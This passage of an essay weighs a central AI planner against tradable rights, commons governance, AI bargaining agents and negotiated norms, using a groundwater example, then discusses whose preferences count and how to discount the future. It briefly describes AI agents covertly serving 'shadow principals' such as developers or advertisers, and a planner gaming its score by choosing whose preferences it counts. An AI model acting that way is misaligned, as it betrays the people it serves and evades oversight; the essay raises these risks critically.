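The argument about power applies even if the planner calculates well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a single AI system that estimates the preferences of all humanity and optimises for them. They argue that no developer able to build it would have an incentive to make it impartial, because developers need investors' money and have to obey the governments of the countries they work in. They expect a "tyranny of creator values" instead. Better computers make this problem worse, because people come to depend on a planner that works well and find it harder to remove.

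This is the best reason to reject a single planner for humanity, but it is a weaker reason to reject a planner for one valley. Courts and legislators can overrule a water agency, and farmers can sell their land and leave, whereas nobody could leave a planner that ran the world.

### Tradable rights and local rules

The simplest alternative is to limit total pumping to 10 units a year, give each farm a right to one unit, and let farms trade. Suppose one farm has fruit trees and would gain 12 from a second unit, while its neighbour grows hay and gains 6 from its first. If the neighbour sells its right for 9, both are better off by 3. Nobody has to tell a planner what the water is worth, and if hay prices rise next year, the neighbour can keep its right. But the farms could trade just as easily if the limit were 20 units, and they would then drain the aquifer.

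Farmers might set the limit themselves. *Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, describes many communities that had done so. Villagers in Switzerland and Japan had managed shared meadows and forests for centuries, and farmers around Valencia in Spain had long shared irrigation canals. In the arrangements that lasted, it was clear who could use the resource, the rules suited local conditions, and most users could help to change them. The monitors were users or answered to them, and penalties started small and rose for repeat offenders. Users also had easy ways to settle disputes, and governments respected their right to organise.

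One of her cases is much like the valley. Cities and companies around Pasadena, California, pumped more water from the Raymond Basin than rain replaced. Pasadena sued the others in 1937, a state agency measured how much they could safely take, and nearly all of them negotiated a settlement that cut their pumping in proportion. A court made the settlement binding in 1944, and users could then sell or lease their rights. They settled the conflict without a single planner, but they relied on a court to enforce the limit and a public agency to measure the water.

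Ostrom also described failures. Users of the groundwater beneath the Mojave Desert tried a similar approach over a much larger area, couldn't agree, and kept overpumping. A small group of farmers who can see each other's pumps is more likely to succeed than a group of thousands who can't. Ostrom picked many of her successful cases because they had lasted, so they show that users can govern a shared resource but not how often they succeed.

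### AI agents that bargain

AI might make such agreements possible for much larger groups. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier proposes that everyone have an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. The idea draws on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could reach a deal without a regulator if bargaining were cheap and easy. It usually isn't, because people have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier thinks AI agents could do this for almost nothing. A delivery truck's agent, for example, could pay the family of a child with asthma when the truck drives past their home, or choose another street if that were cheaper.

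Suppose five of the ten farmers own their land and look 30 years ahead, while the other five are tenants with 12 years left. If everyone holds back instead of pumping two units, each owner gains 70 and each tenant loses 20, so a vote would be tied. Bargaining agents could instead write a contract under which all ten farms hold back and each owner pays 30 to a tenant. Each owner then gains 40 and each tenant gains 10. The contract binds each farm only if the others sign, so no farmer has to hold back alone.

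A tenant who realises how much the owners stand to gain might refuse to sign for less than 100. Krier's remedy is a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and software combines these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same. He argues that exaggerating then only risks losing the deal, which is true if no single member can affect the price, but usually somebody can. Suppose four tenants would accept 20 and the fifth needs 25. The common price has to be at least 25, so the fifth tenant can enter 40, and the owners will still pay because they gain more than that. Krier also suggests charging people a percentage of the price they claim, which would make exaggeration expensive.

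The result also depends on who starts with which rights. If farmers may pump freely, the owners have to pay the tenants to hold back. If everyone has a right to a full aquifer, the tenants would have to pay the owners 350 to drain it. Draining is worth only 100 to them, so they hold back and get nothing. The water is safe in both cases, but the tenants are 30 poorer in the second. When people differ greatly in wealth, the starting rights can also change the outcome, because a poor farmer may sell cheaply to get cash now. Krier calls the starting rights a "constitutional choice" and leaves it to existing law and democratic politics. He also wants the state to enforce contracts and to forbid dangers that nobody should be able to buy permission for, such as man-made pandemics.

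Negotiation between AI agents is still mostly a proposal. Obadia (2026) set out a similar vision for the British research agency ARIA, in which AI agents faithfully represent people. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect AI agents to cut the cost of searching and contracting, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to compare. They say only evidence can settle whether people will be better off overall. Easier negotiation may also destroy information. A reader of Krier's essay observed that AI lets job applicants send out endless tailored applications, which makes it harder to match people with jobs. Objections to a new well would likewise reveal less about how much people care if agents made them effortless to file.

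The agents may not be loyal either. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that an agent may also serve "shadow principals", such as its developer, a platform or advertisers. Krier expects people to abandon disloyal agents for better ones, but they would first have to notice the disloyalty, which is hard when an agent makes thousands of small deals a day. If most agents came from one company, it could influence both sides of many negotiations, which would concentrate the power that opponents of a single planner want to disperse.

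### Norms in place of a plan

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose using many AI systems, each following norms that the people it affects have negotiated for its role. Self-driving cars would obey traffic rules, and personal assistants would refuse to harm third parties. In the valley, each farm could have an AI system to run its pumps. Every system would have to report how much it pumps and stay below an agreed limit, but could otherwise pursue its farmer's goals.

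A short list of rules requires much less information than a plan, because an AI system can follow the rules without knowing everyone's preferences. Rules also require less agreement. Farmers can accept a limit on pumping without agreeing on how to weigh an orchard against a wetland. An operator who adds up utilities would have to decide how to weigh them.

Farmers may still fail to agree on the limit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems could then follow norms that people would have agreed to, but this again relies on hypothetical consent. They also point out that disagreement does little damage when each system mostly affects its own user, since users can make different choices. They acknowledge that disagreement is more dangerous in cases like the aquifer, where every farm's pumping affects all the others. They hope people will at least negotiate minimum standards to avoid the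 worst outcomes.

### Chile's Cybersyn and a simulated economy

There is little direct evidence on how a computerised planner compares with these alternatives. The best-known attempt to build one for a country's industry is Project Cybersyn, which the British management theorist Stafford Beer designed for Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile from 1971. State-owned factories sent production figures to the capital by telex, and software checked them for unusual changes. Factory managers had a chance to fix a problem before the system reported it to their superiors. During a strike by truck owners in October 1972, the government used the telex network to locate shortages and direct the trucks it still had.

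A military coup ended Cybersyn in September 1973, before it was fully in operation, so we can't tell from it whether such a system would have improved the economy. Fernández Salguero draws on a history by Eden Medina to argue that Cybersyn is important for its design, in which computers collected reports and people made the decisions. That made it closer to a warning system than to a planner that chooses for everyone. The coup is also relevant to the argument about power, because whoever takes over a government takes over its planning system too.

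Fernández Salguero's own experiment, a single-author preprint from June 2026, is a computer simulation. It generates artificial economies with 150 industries and lets a planner and two kinds of market run each of them. In the basic market, 140 firms adjust their output as prices change. The enhanced market has smoother prices and more hedging, which in the model simply adds to supply. A separate program scores each result on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption, pollution and violations of rights. Lower scores are better:

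| | Planner | Enhanced market | Basic market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss in ten economies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Average loss in five further economies | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Unmet demand for essentials in a simulated fuel crisis | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The planner won in every economy, whatever weights the scoring program gave to the eleven losses. Another program searched for shocks that would make the planner lose and found none, although it tried only 18 steps for each type of economy.

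Fernández Salguero nevertheless says the results don't show that planning is better, because the simulation favoured the planner. It assigned firms to industries at random and never let them move, so in a typical economy 61 of the 150 industries had no firm, while the planner supplied all 150. The planner also had a rule that raised the supply of essentials towards 94% of demand where capacity allowed, but the markets had no emergency measures. The simulation fixed the planner's rights violations at zero, whatever the shock.

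These assumptions exclude most of the case against planning. The planner's estimates of demand were off by about 3%, but it received the true table of what every industry needs from the others, along with a summary of the local information that Hayek thought nobody could centralise. Setting its rights violations to zero removes the argument about power. That leaves only the calculation, which computers could already do. Fernández Salguero proposes a fairer test in which planners and firms use the same technology, each sees only what it could plausibly know, and rights violations result from what the institutions do. He also notes that the simulation has no local bodies with powers of their own, so it doesn't test Ostrom's approach.

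### Missing people and missing prices

Defenders of planning reply that bargaining serves only the people who can take part. Krier would give poor people free agents or computing credits, but this helps only those who are alive and know that a decision affects them. A child who will farm the valley in forty years can't instruct an agent or offer the owners money. The state could appoint an agent for future farmers, but would have to decide what the agent should ask for and how much it could spend. A planner's operator faces the same questions when it gives future people standing.

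They also reply that prices miss systemic effects unless someone makes rules to include them. Mises himself gave the example of a waterworks that would spoil a waterfall. The builder's accounts can include lost tourist income but not lost beauty. Mises was right that people can weigh the beauty directly against the money, but someone has to do this on behalf of everyone who loves the waterfall. Krier cites 1986 work by the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showing that such side effects are the rule in real markets. Making people's plans compatible isn't enough either. If ten farmers each plan to pump two units of water, their plans are compatible until the water runs out in the tenth year.

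These replies are convincing about the need for common rules, but they don't show that one system should make all the decisions. Under each alternative, a court, a legislature or the farmers themselves must set a limit on pumping. A planner could forecast how long the water would last under different limits, while the farmers choose the limit and trade within it. This would keep most local decisions with the people who have local knowledge and let the farmers reject a bad forecast. But it would also leave the limit to whoever has a vote this year, including five tenants who would be gone before most of the dry years.

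## Whose preferences count

Suppose all ten farmers own their land but will retire in 12 years and leave the valley. Like the tenants with 12 years left on their leases, each gets 140 if they all pump two units and 120 if they all hold back. All ten prefer pumping, so a planner using any aggregation rule that follows unanimous preferences will drain the aquifer, whether it adds up utilities, protects the worst-off farmer or holds a vote.

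If the ten people who will take over the farms also have standing, their first 12 years count too. Each successor gets 120 after restraint but only 60, or 5 a year, after pumping, because the aquifer is dry. The total for each farm is then 240 for restraint and 200 for pumping, so a planner that adds up utilities chooses restraint. It would do so as long as a successor counted for more than one third as much as an owner, because restraint loses the owner 20 and gains the successor 60.

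Retiring owners would normally sell their farms, and a buyer should pay more for a farm with water under it. If the price reflected the successor's extra 60, the owners would have a selfish reason to want the valley to hold back. *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar effect in a game about a shared resource. Players generally cooperated more with the next generation if they had a 50% chance of inheriting the resource themselves. The effect disappeared when the researchers played sounds of people chatting, perhaps because these made the group seem larger and a personal benefit less likely. But a sale protects successors only if buyers can tell what condition the resource is in and somebody owns it, and nobody owns the climate.

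### Users and everyone else

An operator might count only the preferences of people who use the planner or pay for it. In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it takes account of everyone it affects. They imagine Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it is making politics more polarised, and leaves it running. The system is directly aligned because it does what Mark wants, but it isn't socially aligned. Nor would a planner be socially aligned if it served the ten farmers perfectly while the ground sank under a nearby village.

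The case for counting the villagers' preferences is that they suffer a harm they never agreed to and aren't compensated for. Economists call such a harm an externality. Systemic effects fall largely on people who have no part in the decision, so a planner that counts only its users' preferences will miss many of the effects it was meant to consider.

It is hard to decide whose preferences count because almost every decision affects somebody. When one company improves its AI system, its rival loses customers, and Korinek and Balwit point out that society accepts this harm because competition benefits consumers. An operator therefore needs a view of which harms are acceptable before it can tell whose complaints count. Korinek and Balwit also expect agreement to shrink as the group grows, and at the scale of the world they can name only a few points of near-universal agreement, such as avoiding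 human extinction. They propose that an AI system should follow the comparisons on which society broadly agrees, and that politics should settle the rest. That is a sensible minimum, but it leaves open what the planner should do about the aquifer if the villagers and the farmers disagree.

### Children and people not yet born

Baum notes that about a quarter of humanity is under 15. Elections exclude children because they lack the judgement to choose a government. That is a good reason not to ask young children about groundwater policy, but it doesn't justify ignoring their future welfare, which a planner can count without giving them a vote. Baum thinks that excluding children may do little harm as long as their parents have standing, because parents invest so heavily in them. But parents don't always share their children's views. Young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender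 people, for example, which would matter if a planner set rules for public behaviour.

The demographer Paul Demeny suggested in 1986 that parents should cast extra votes on their children's behalf. Kamijo, Hizen and colleagues (2018), in *Voting on behalf of a future generation*, studied a version in which some people cast an extra vote for a future generation. They predicted that this would also change how everyone else voted, because a single vote would be less likely to decide the result. If so, an operator can't work out the effect of proxy votes by adding them to the previous vote totals.

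People who don't exist yet have the most at stake in delayed effects, and there may be vastly more of them than people alive today. But the economist Stephen Marglin, whom Baum quotes, took it as an axiom in 1963 that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. On his view, future people matter to the government exactly as much as present people care about them. Another objection to counting them is that if everyone who might live in the next million years counted equally, the living would have almost no say in their own affairs. A discount factor would reduce this effect, but the operator must still decide whether future people have any standing before discounting their benefits.

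Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare*, adds that economists can't survey people who are not yet born. For the aquifer this matters little, because anyone who farms there will want water. The non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is more serious. A decision about water changes who moves to the valley, who marries whom and when they conceive, and therefore which people are born. After a few generations, probably nobody living there would have existed if the planner had chosen differently.

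Say that pumping leads to a future in which Carla takes over one of the farms, and restraint leads to one in which Dora does. Carla has a dry well and a utility of only 60, but she is glad to be alive. She can't complain that restraint would have been better for her, because under restraint she would never have lived. The planner therefore has no fixed set of future preferences to satisfy, and its choice depends on whom it counts. If never existing has a utility of 0, the totals for the farm are:

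| Who has standing | Pumping | Restraint | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner, who exists either way | 140 | 120 | Pump |
| The owner and Carla | 200 | 120 | Pump |
| The owner and Dora | 140 | 240 | Hold back |
| The owner and whoever farms next | 200 | 240 | Hold back |

Carla and Dora would each prefer the plan that creates her. The last row avoids this problem by giving standing to whoever becomes the next farmer, rather than to a particular person. Parfit proposed a principle that supports this approach: if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. A planner that follows this principle compares how well two different groups of people would do, instead of giving particular people what they want.

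The principle gives no guidance if the plans lead to different numbers of people. Suppose pumping attracts three successors to each farm, with a utility of 45 each. The total is then 275 for pumping and 240 for restraint, but the average is about 69 for pumping and 120 for restraint. Philosophers still disagree about whether to use the total, the average or neither, and surveying living people could not settle the question.

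### Animals and AI systems

The case for counting animals is that many of them can suffer and the planner's decisions can hurt them. Robots already manage livestock in some places, and Baum warns that robots that learn their values only from farm managers may treat animals worse than human farmhands do, because the farmhands feel some sympathy. One argument against counting animals is that their preferences are hard to measure. Researchers can watch a cow or scan its brain, but they need sweeping assumptions to infer what it wants. Another is that a planner that gave every frog in the wetland the same weight as every farmer would mainly serve the frogs, because there are so many of them. The operator can reduce both problems by counting animals' suffering, with a weight it is prepared to defend, without trying to guess their views on water policy. Plants and rivers have no preferences, so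 a planner of this kind can protect them only because people or animals need or value them.

AI systems might also have a claim to be counted. Baum cites a proposal by the legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard to give legal standing to an AI system that can interact in complex ways, is conscious of itself and can pursue the benefit of a group. If a system deserved standing as much as a human does, refusing to count it would be hard to reconcile with democratic equality. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the main argument against counting AI systems, which is that they are easy to copy and could soon outvote all humans. Baum finds this argument uncomfortable because South Africa's white minority also denied the vote to a majority that would have outvoted it.

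His comparison leaves out the fact that an operator could make a million copies of an AI system the day before a decision in order to win it. One remedy is to have all the copies share the original's weight, so that the operator gains nothing by copying, although copies that later developed separate lives could fairly object. Yampolskiy would avoid the problem by never building systems that merit standing. Baum replies that these may be among the most capable and useful systems, so society would lose their benefits by not building them.

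### Which of a person's preferences count

Ann and Ben both want the valley's one spare unit of water, which is worth 10 to either of them. Ann has four cousins in the valley, and each would gain 2 from seeing her get it. A planner that counts everything people want calculates a total value of 18 for giving the water to Ann and 10 for giving it to Ben. Ben loses because he has fewer relatives there.

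Ronald Dworkin called wishes like the cousins' external preferences, meaning preferences about what other people should get rather than about one's own life, which he called personal preferences. He argued that counting external preferences violates the principle that each person counts for one, because Ben's share then depends on how much others like or respect him. The calculation would be the same if the cousins disliked Ben's religion instead of loving Ann.

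Excluding all external preferences would also exclude a retiring owner's concern for whoever farms next, and everyone's concern for the wetland. Manski criticises economists for usually assuming that people care only about themselves, and wants social welfare functions to include people's views on fairness and on how others live. He acknowledges that some of those views favour discrimination. Whether a planner should count external preferences depends on who already has standing. Ann's own preference for the water is already in the total, so adding her cousins' concern for her counts her interest more than once. If future farmers have no standing, the planner considers their interests only through the owners' concern for them. An operator who excludes external preferences therefore has a stronger obligation to give standing to everyone whose interests were represented only through those preferences.

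Deciding whose preferences count is hardest when some people's preferences are malicious. If nine farmers each gain 2 units of utility from seeing a tenth ruined, and he loses 15, adding up utilities favours ruining him by 18 to 15. An operator could deny malicious people standing altogether, as some democracies deny prisoners the vote. But someone has to define who counts as malicious, and Baum cites Michel Foucault's history of madness as evidence that such definitions change greatly over time.

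Harsanyi excluded preferences for harming others but still counted the other preferences of the people who held them. He argued that we count someone's preferences out of goodwill towards that person, and that goodwill towards one person can't require helping him to hurt another. The nine farmers' preference for water therefore counts in full, but their wish to ruin their neighbour doesn't count. This is persuasive, though the principle comes from Harsanyi's ethics and would hold even if everyone in the valley voted against it. It is also hard to apply, because a vote to cut a neighbour's water could come from spite or from an honest belief that he wastes it. Guaranteeing each person a minimum share protects the neighbour without requiring anyone to judge the voters' motives.

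People may also have preferences about the aggregation rule, such as wanting the planner to put the worst-off first. Manski suggests that economists find out what these are instead of choosing a rule themselves. He sees that the planner would then need a second-order welfare function to combine people's views about the first one, so it could never draw everything from the people it serves. For the reservoir shared by Upland and Lowland, adding up utilities selected plan A, multiplying gains selected plan B, and protecting the worst-off selected plan C. Suppose ten residents rank the three rules like this:

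| Residents | Best rule | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Add up | Multiply | Worst-off first |
| 3 | Worst-off first | Multiply | Add up |
| 3 | Multiply | Worst-off first | Add up |

If the planner picks the rule with the most first choices, it adds up people's utilities and builds plan A. If it compares the rules in pairs, multiplying utilities beats adding them by 6 to 4 and beats putting the worst-off first by 7 to 3, so the planner builds plan B. Even after asking people which rule to use, the operator still has to choose how to count their answers.

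### Equal weights, stakes and strength of feeling

People with standing need not all have the same influence. The operator can weight them equally, by how much the decision affects their lives (their stake), or by how strongly they feel about it. Stake and strength of feeling often differ. For example, a birdwatcher may care passionately about a marsh she visits twice a year, while a farmer who would go bankrupt without its water may be resigned to losing it.

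In this invented case, three groups each want the same water for a different use. The last three columns multiply the number of people by the weight each one gets:

| Group and what it wants | People | Stake each | Strength each | Equal weights | By stake | By strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Townspeople: cheaper tap water | 50 | 1 | 1 | **50** | 50 | 50 |
| Farmers: irrigation | 10 | 8 | 4 | 10 | **80** | 40 |
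| Birdwatchers: a marsh | 5 | 1 | 20 | 5 | 5 | **100** |

Equal weights are easy to check and give nobody a reason to exaggerate how much they care, but they let fifty people save a little money by bankrupting ten farmers. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that democratic power should be proportional to people's stakes. Their rule protects the farmers, but somebody has to assess the stakes, and farmers and birdwatchers will disagree about whether losing a marsh is a small harm. Bachmann and colleagues also accept that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages of building an AI system.

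A planner that adds up utilities weights preferences by strength, provided it can compare utilities between people. This rewards people who exaggerate and gives fanatics a great deal of influence. Measuring strength by what people would pay adds another distortion, because rich people can pay more. Manski discusses a review by Patricio Domínguez-Rivera and Steven Raphael, who observed that this kind of analysis could result in a recommendation to move police from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one. They still defended the method, arguing that the winners could in principle compensate the losers. But the poor neighbourhood is still worse off if nobody actually compensates it.

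### Representatives for the absent

Someone else can speak for people who can't speak for themselves. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires Welsh public bodies to meet present needs without compromising future generations' ability to meet theirs. It also created a commissioner who advises these bodies, reviews how they consider the long term and makes recommendations. A public body must publish its response and needs a good reason to reject a recommendation, but the commissioner has no veto. In 2019, the Welsh government cited cost and environmental effects when it cancelled a planned motorway that the commissioner had opposed, so it is hard to tell how much her opposition influenced the decision. That year, a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use the Act to challenge a school closure, because she read its duties as broad aims that individuals can't enforce.

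Offices that represent future generations depend on the goodwill of present voters. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and let the post lapse after one five-year term.

In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) tested the representation of future generations in a laboratory experiment in Japan. Students played a game in groups of three, with each group standing for a generation. Each group chose whether to share 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. If it took the larger sum, both amounts fell by 900 yen for the next group. Each chain had five groups, which chose in turn and could see what earlier groups in their chain had done. In seven of the twelve chains, the researchers told one member of each group to negotiate for later groups, although that member's own pay still came from the current group's choice.

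| | No representative | With a representative |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that made the sustainable choice | 7 of 25 (28%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| The same, where every member scored as generous | 7 of 16 | 8 of 14 |
| The same, in all other groups | 0 of 9 | 13 of 21 |

The generosity scores came from a questionnaire about sharing money with others. The representatives added a vote and also seem to have persuaded people. In groups with a representative, 54% of the other members ended up favouring the sustainable choice, compared with 28% of people in groups without one.

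Kamijo and colleagues warn that Japanese students may have done what they thought their professors wanted, and that the "future" groups were sitting in the waiting room. The results for whole chains are also less encouraging than the average, since only one of the seven chains with representatives made the sustainable choice all five times. In the last generation, two of those seven chose sustainably, compared with three of the five chains without representatives. These numbers are too small to show that the effect fades, but preserving an aquifer requires restraint from every generation. The representatives also had an easy job because they knew that later groups would want more money, whereas a representative for the valley in 2080 would have to guess whether its people wanted farms at all.

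Later studies have asked individuals to imagine the future themselves. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021), players first took the next generation's position and said what they would ask of the present one, then returned to their own position and chose. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made the sustainable choice 15.8% more likely. In Kuo and colleagues' own online survey in Taiwan, with 950 valid responses, a random half of the participants answered from the position of a future generation. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax over a scheme without one by 11%, although nobody had to pay the tax. Kuo and colleagues also report that representatives for future people changed decisions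 in rural Bangladesh but had little effect in its cities, and that another study found no effect on donations to environmental groups.

Representatives may also favour some future people over others. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two experiments that used the same kind of game. One put 1,393 people in artificial groups, and the other, with 1,781 people, compared Japanese and Chinese nationality. In both, people chose more sustainably if the benefits went to future members of their own group, and more selfishly if they went to outsiders. A farmer who speaks for the valley's future may think of her grandchildren and overlook the migrants who will work there.

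### The planner cannot choose its own electorate

The four views differ on who counts. If the planner's job is to maximise welfare, every being with welfare counts, including animals and future people, and excluding any of them needs a special justification. Those who favour idealised preferences usually start with living humans. Yudkowsky's proposal extrapolates the volition of humankind, so animals and future people benefit only if humans, on reflection, would care about them. Baum finds this ironic because some of the proposal's supporters hope that technologically enhanced "posthumans" will replace humanity, while most living people might prefer to stay as they are.

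On the third view, people who must live under a decision should be able to take part in making it, which puts villagers and older children in a strong position and leaves everyone else dependent on representatives. Opponents of a single planner base standing on property, citizenship and local membership. This leaves out the unborn almost entirely, but it has the advantage that a villager whom the farmers' association ignores can still go to court or lobby the legislature. If a single planner is wrong about who has standing, the mistake affects every decision it makes.

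The planner can't settle who should count by asking people, because somebody must first decide whom to ask. Baum illustrated this with women's suffrage. If the planner asks only the ten retiring owners whether their successors should have standing, all ten have reason to refuse, because each stands to lose 20. If it includes the successors and adds up utilities, the answer is yes, so each group confirms its own membership. Robert Goodin showed in 2007 that giving a say to everyone a decision affects is also circular, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, and that depends on who belongs to it. He concluded that the group should include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for large questions means nearly everybody. Baum and Slavkovik make the related point that combining people's moral views in an AI system depends on moral commitments that the process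 can't supply, and often hides where those commitments entered.

A planner that could influence whose preferences it counts would also be dangerous, because it could raise its score by dropping people who are hard to please or by favouring policies that fill the valley with people who are easy to please. Baum warns that people trying to manipulate such a system might change the makeup of society through fertility policy or even genocide.

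Someone outside the planner therefore has to choose its electorate, publish the reasons and hear complaints from those left out. The planner can help by running the same decision with several defensible electorates. If they all lead to the same plan, nobody needs to settle whose preferences count before acting. In the aquifer case, the plan changes once a successor counts for a third as much as an owner. The planner can report that figure to the legislature or court that has to decide, but it can't derive the right weight from either group's preferences.

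## How far ahead to look, and how to weigh the future

If the people who will take over the valley's farms have standing, the planner must still decide how much their loss in fifty years counts against the owners' gain today. Governments and companies usually multiply later benefits by a discount factor. There are three separate reasons for doing so:

- impatience, which economists call pure time preference: people want good things sooner simply because they are sooner;
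- expected wealth: if people will be richer in fifty years, an extra dollar will do them less good than it does people now;
- uncertainty: the benefit may never arrive, for example because nobody will be there to enjoy it.

An operator needs to distinguish these, because expected wealth is a reason to discount money but not utility. The values in the aquifer example are utilities, so they already reflect how much good the water does for whoever gets it. A planner that discounted them because future farmers will be rich would count that wealth twice. If the aquifer runs dry, future farmers may instead be poorer than today's, and an extra dollar will then do them more good.

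### The Ramsey formula

The mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out in 1928 how much a nation should save, and economists still use a formula based on his work:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *r* is the yearly rate at which the planner discounts money, *g* is the yearly growth in what the average person consumes, and *δ* is the yearly rate at which the planner discounts utility. A positive *δ* can stand for impatience or for the risk that society won't survive. The term *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if *η* is 2, it does a quarter as much.

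The best-known dispute about these numbers concerns climate change. In 2006, the economist Nicholas Stern led a review for the British government that called for large, early cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, whose own model favoured a gradual start, replied in 2007 that Stern's conclusion depended on his discount rate. Their figures were roughly these:

| | *δ* | *η* | *g* | *r* | Value today of $1,000 in 100 years |
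|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $5 |

Stern thought it unfair to give people's welfare less weight because they are born later. His 0.1% annual rate allows only for the risk of extinction, which at that rate is nearly 10% a century. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, object that he ignored agent-relative ethics, which allows people to care more about those closer to them. They trace this tradition to David Hume. They think most people around the world see future generations this way, and that it justifies discounting later people's welfare.

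However, closeness is a poor argument for a constant discount rate. A farmer may care more about her children than about her great-grandchildren, but she has no reason to care less about strangers in the year 3000 than about strangers in 2900. A constant rate of 1.5% a year would still give the later strangers less than a quarter of the weight.

Nordhaus's discount rate is 4.1 percentage points higher than Stern's. Impatience (*δ*) accounts for only 1.4 of those points, less than its prominence in the dispute suggests. The other 2.7 come from expected wealth.

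Nordhaus argued that the discount rate should match what people earn on other investments. If a factory returns 5.5% a year, spending the money on something that returns less leaves future people worse off. But this is true only if somebody builds the factory and passes on the proceeds to them. In the aquifer example, even that wouldn't make up for the loss. If we treat the farms' utilities as money, each farm could save the extra 3 a year that it earns by pumping two units, at 5.5%. After ten years, the fund would yield 3 × (1.055¹⁰ − 1), or about 2.1 a year, but the farm would have lost 5 a year because the water is gone. Restraint is therefore the better choice in the valley at either economist's rate. The choice of rate matters more when the harm arrives a century after the decision.

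Economists as a group are less divided than these two. Drupp et al. (2015) surveyed 197 experts, whose recommended long-term rates had a median of 2% and a mean of 2.25%. Only a minority recommended a rate in line with the Ramsey formula, but 92% were comfortable with a rate somewhere between 1% and 3%. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) also describes economist Antony Millner's result that planners who disagree about all the ethical questions behind discounting can still come to agree on the long-run rate. But even within the experts' narrow range, the choice of rate makes a large difference over time. At 1%, $1,000 in a hundred years is worth $370 today, and at 3% it is worth $52.

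### People who discount at different rates

A planner that aggregates people's own preferences has to combine rates that differ much more than the experts' do. Suppose one farmer discounts utility at 1% a year and another at 7%, and the planner adds up their utilities with equal weights. Compounded continuously, a rate *r* gives a discount factor of *e*^(−*rt*) for a delay of *t* years. The average of the two farmers' factors is

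*A*(*t*) = ½(*e*^(−0.01*t*) + *e*^(−0.07*t*)),

and the single rate that would give the same result is −ln *A*(*t*)/*t*:

| Years ahead | Patient farmer's factor | Impatient farmer's factor | Average | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.932 | 0.961 | 4.0% |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.6% |
| 50 | 0.607 | 0.030 | 0.318 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.001 | 0.184 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 0.050 | almost 0 | 0.025 | 1.2% |

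For next year, the planner uses a rate halfway between the two farmers' discount rates. The impatient farmer hardly cares about what happens a century ahead, so the patient farmer's preferences decide almost everything that far out. This compromise leads the planner to revise its own plans, even though it seems sensible.

*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) gives the example of a household with two members, Constantine, whose daily discount factor is 0.5, and Patience, whose factor is 0.8. The household can have 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow. Waiting is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 in total, against 20 for taking the 10 now, so they take the 10. If the choice is between 10 tomorrow and 15 the day after, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait. But when tomorrow comes, the household is back to comparing 20 with 19.5, and it takes the 10 even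 though neither member's preferences have changed.

Jackson and Yariv's *Collective dynamic choice* (2015) proves that the problem extends beyond adding up utilities. Suppose the members of a group share the same stream of outcomes and each discounts at a constant rate, but their rates differ. Then any collective utility function that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't simply follow one member must be time-inconsistent, meaning that it reverses its choices as time passes. This holds however small the difference in rates.

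The reason is easiest to see for a planner that adds up utilities. If Ann is indifferent between two plans but Ben isn't, the planner's preference between them depends only on Ben. Delaying both plans by a year must then multiply the gap between their scores by Ben's discount factor. When only Ann has a preference between two plans, the same delay must multiply the gap by her discount factor. A planner with one constant discount factor can't do both if Ann's and Ben's factors differ.

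### Keeping to the plan

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that a planner can serve people with different discount factors and still keep to its plans. They separate three properties that are easy to confuse:

- time consistency: the plan that is best today will still be best tomorrow;
- time invariance: the planner judges the future in the same way whatever today's date is;
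- stationarity: delaying two options by the same amount never changes which is better.

Any two of these imply the third. When people's discount factors differ, the planner can't have stationarity, so it must also give up either consistency or invariance. Jackson and Yariv assumed the planner would keep invariance. If it gives up invariance instead, it can stay consistent by multiplying each person's weight by that person's discount factor every period. After a day, Constantine's weight is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. Taking 10 at once is then worth 13 and waiting for 15 is worth 13.35, as in the original plan, so the household waits.

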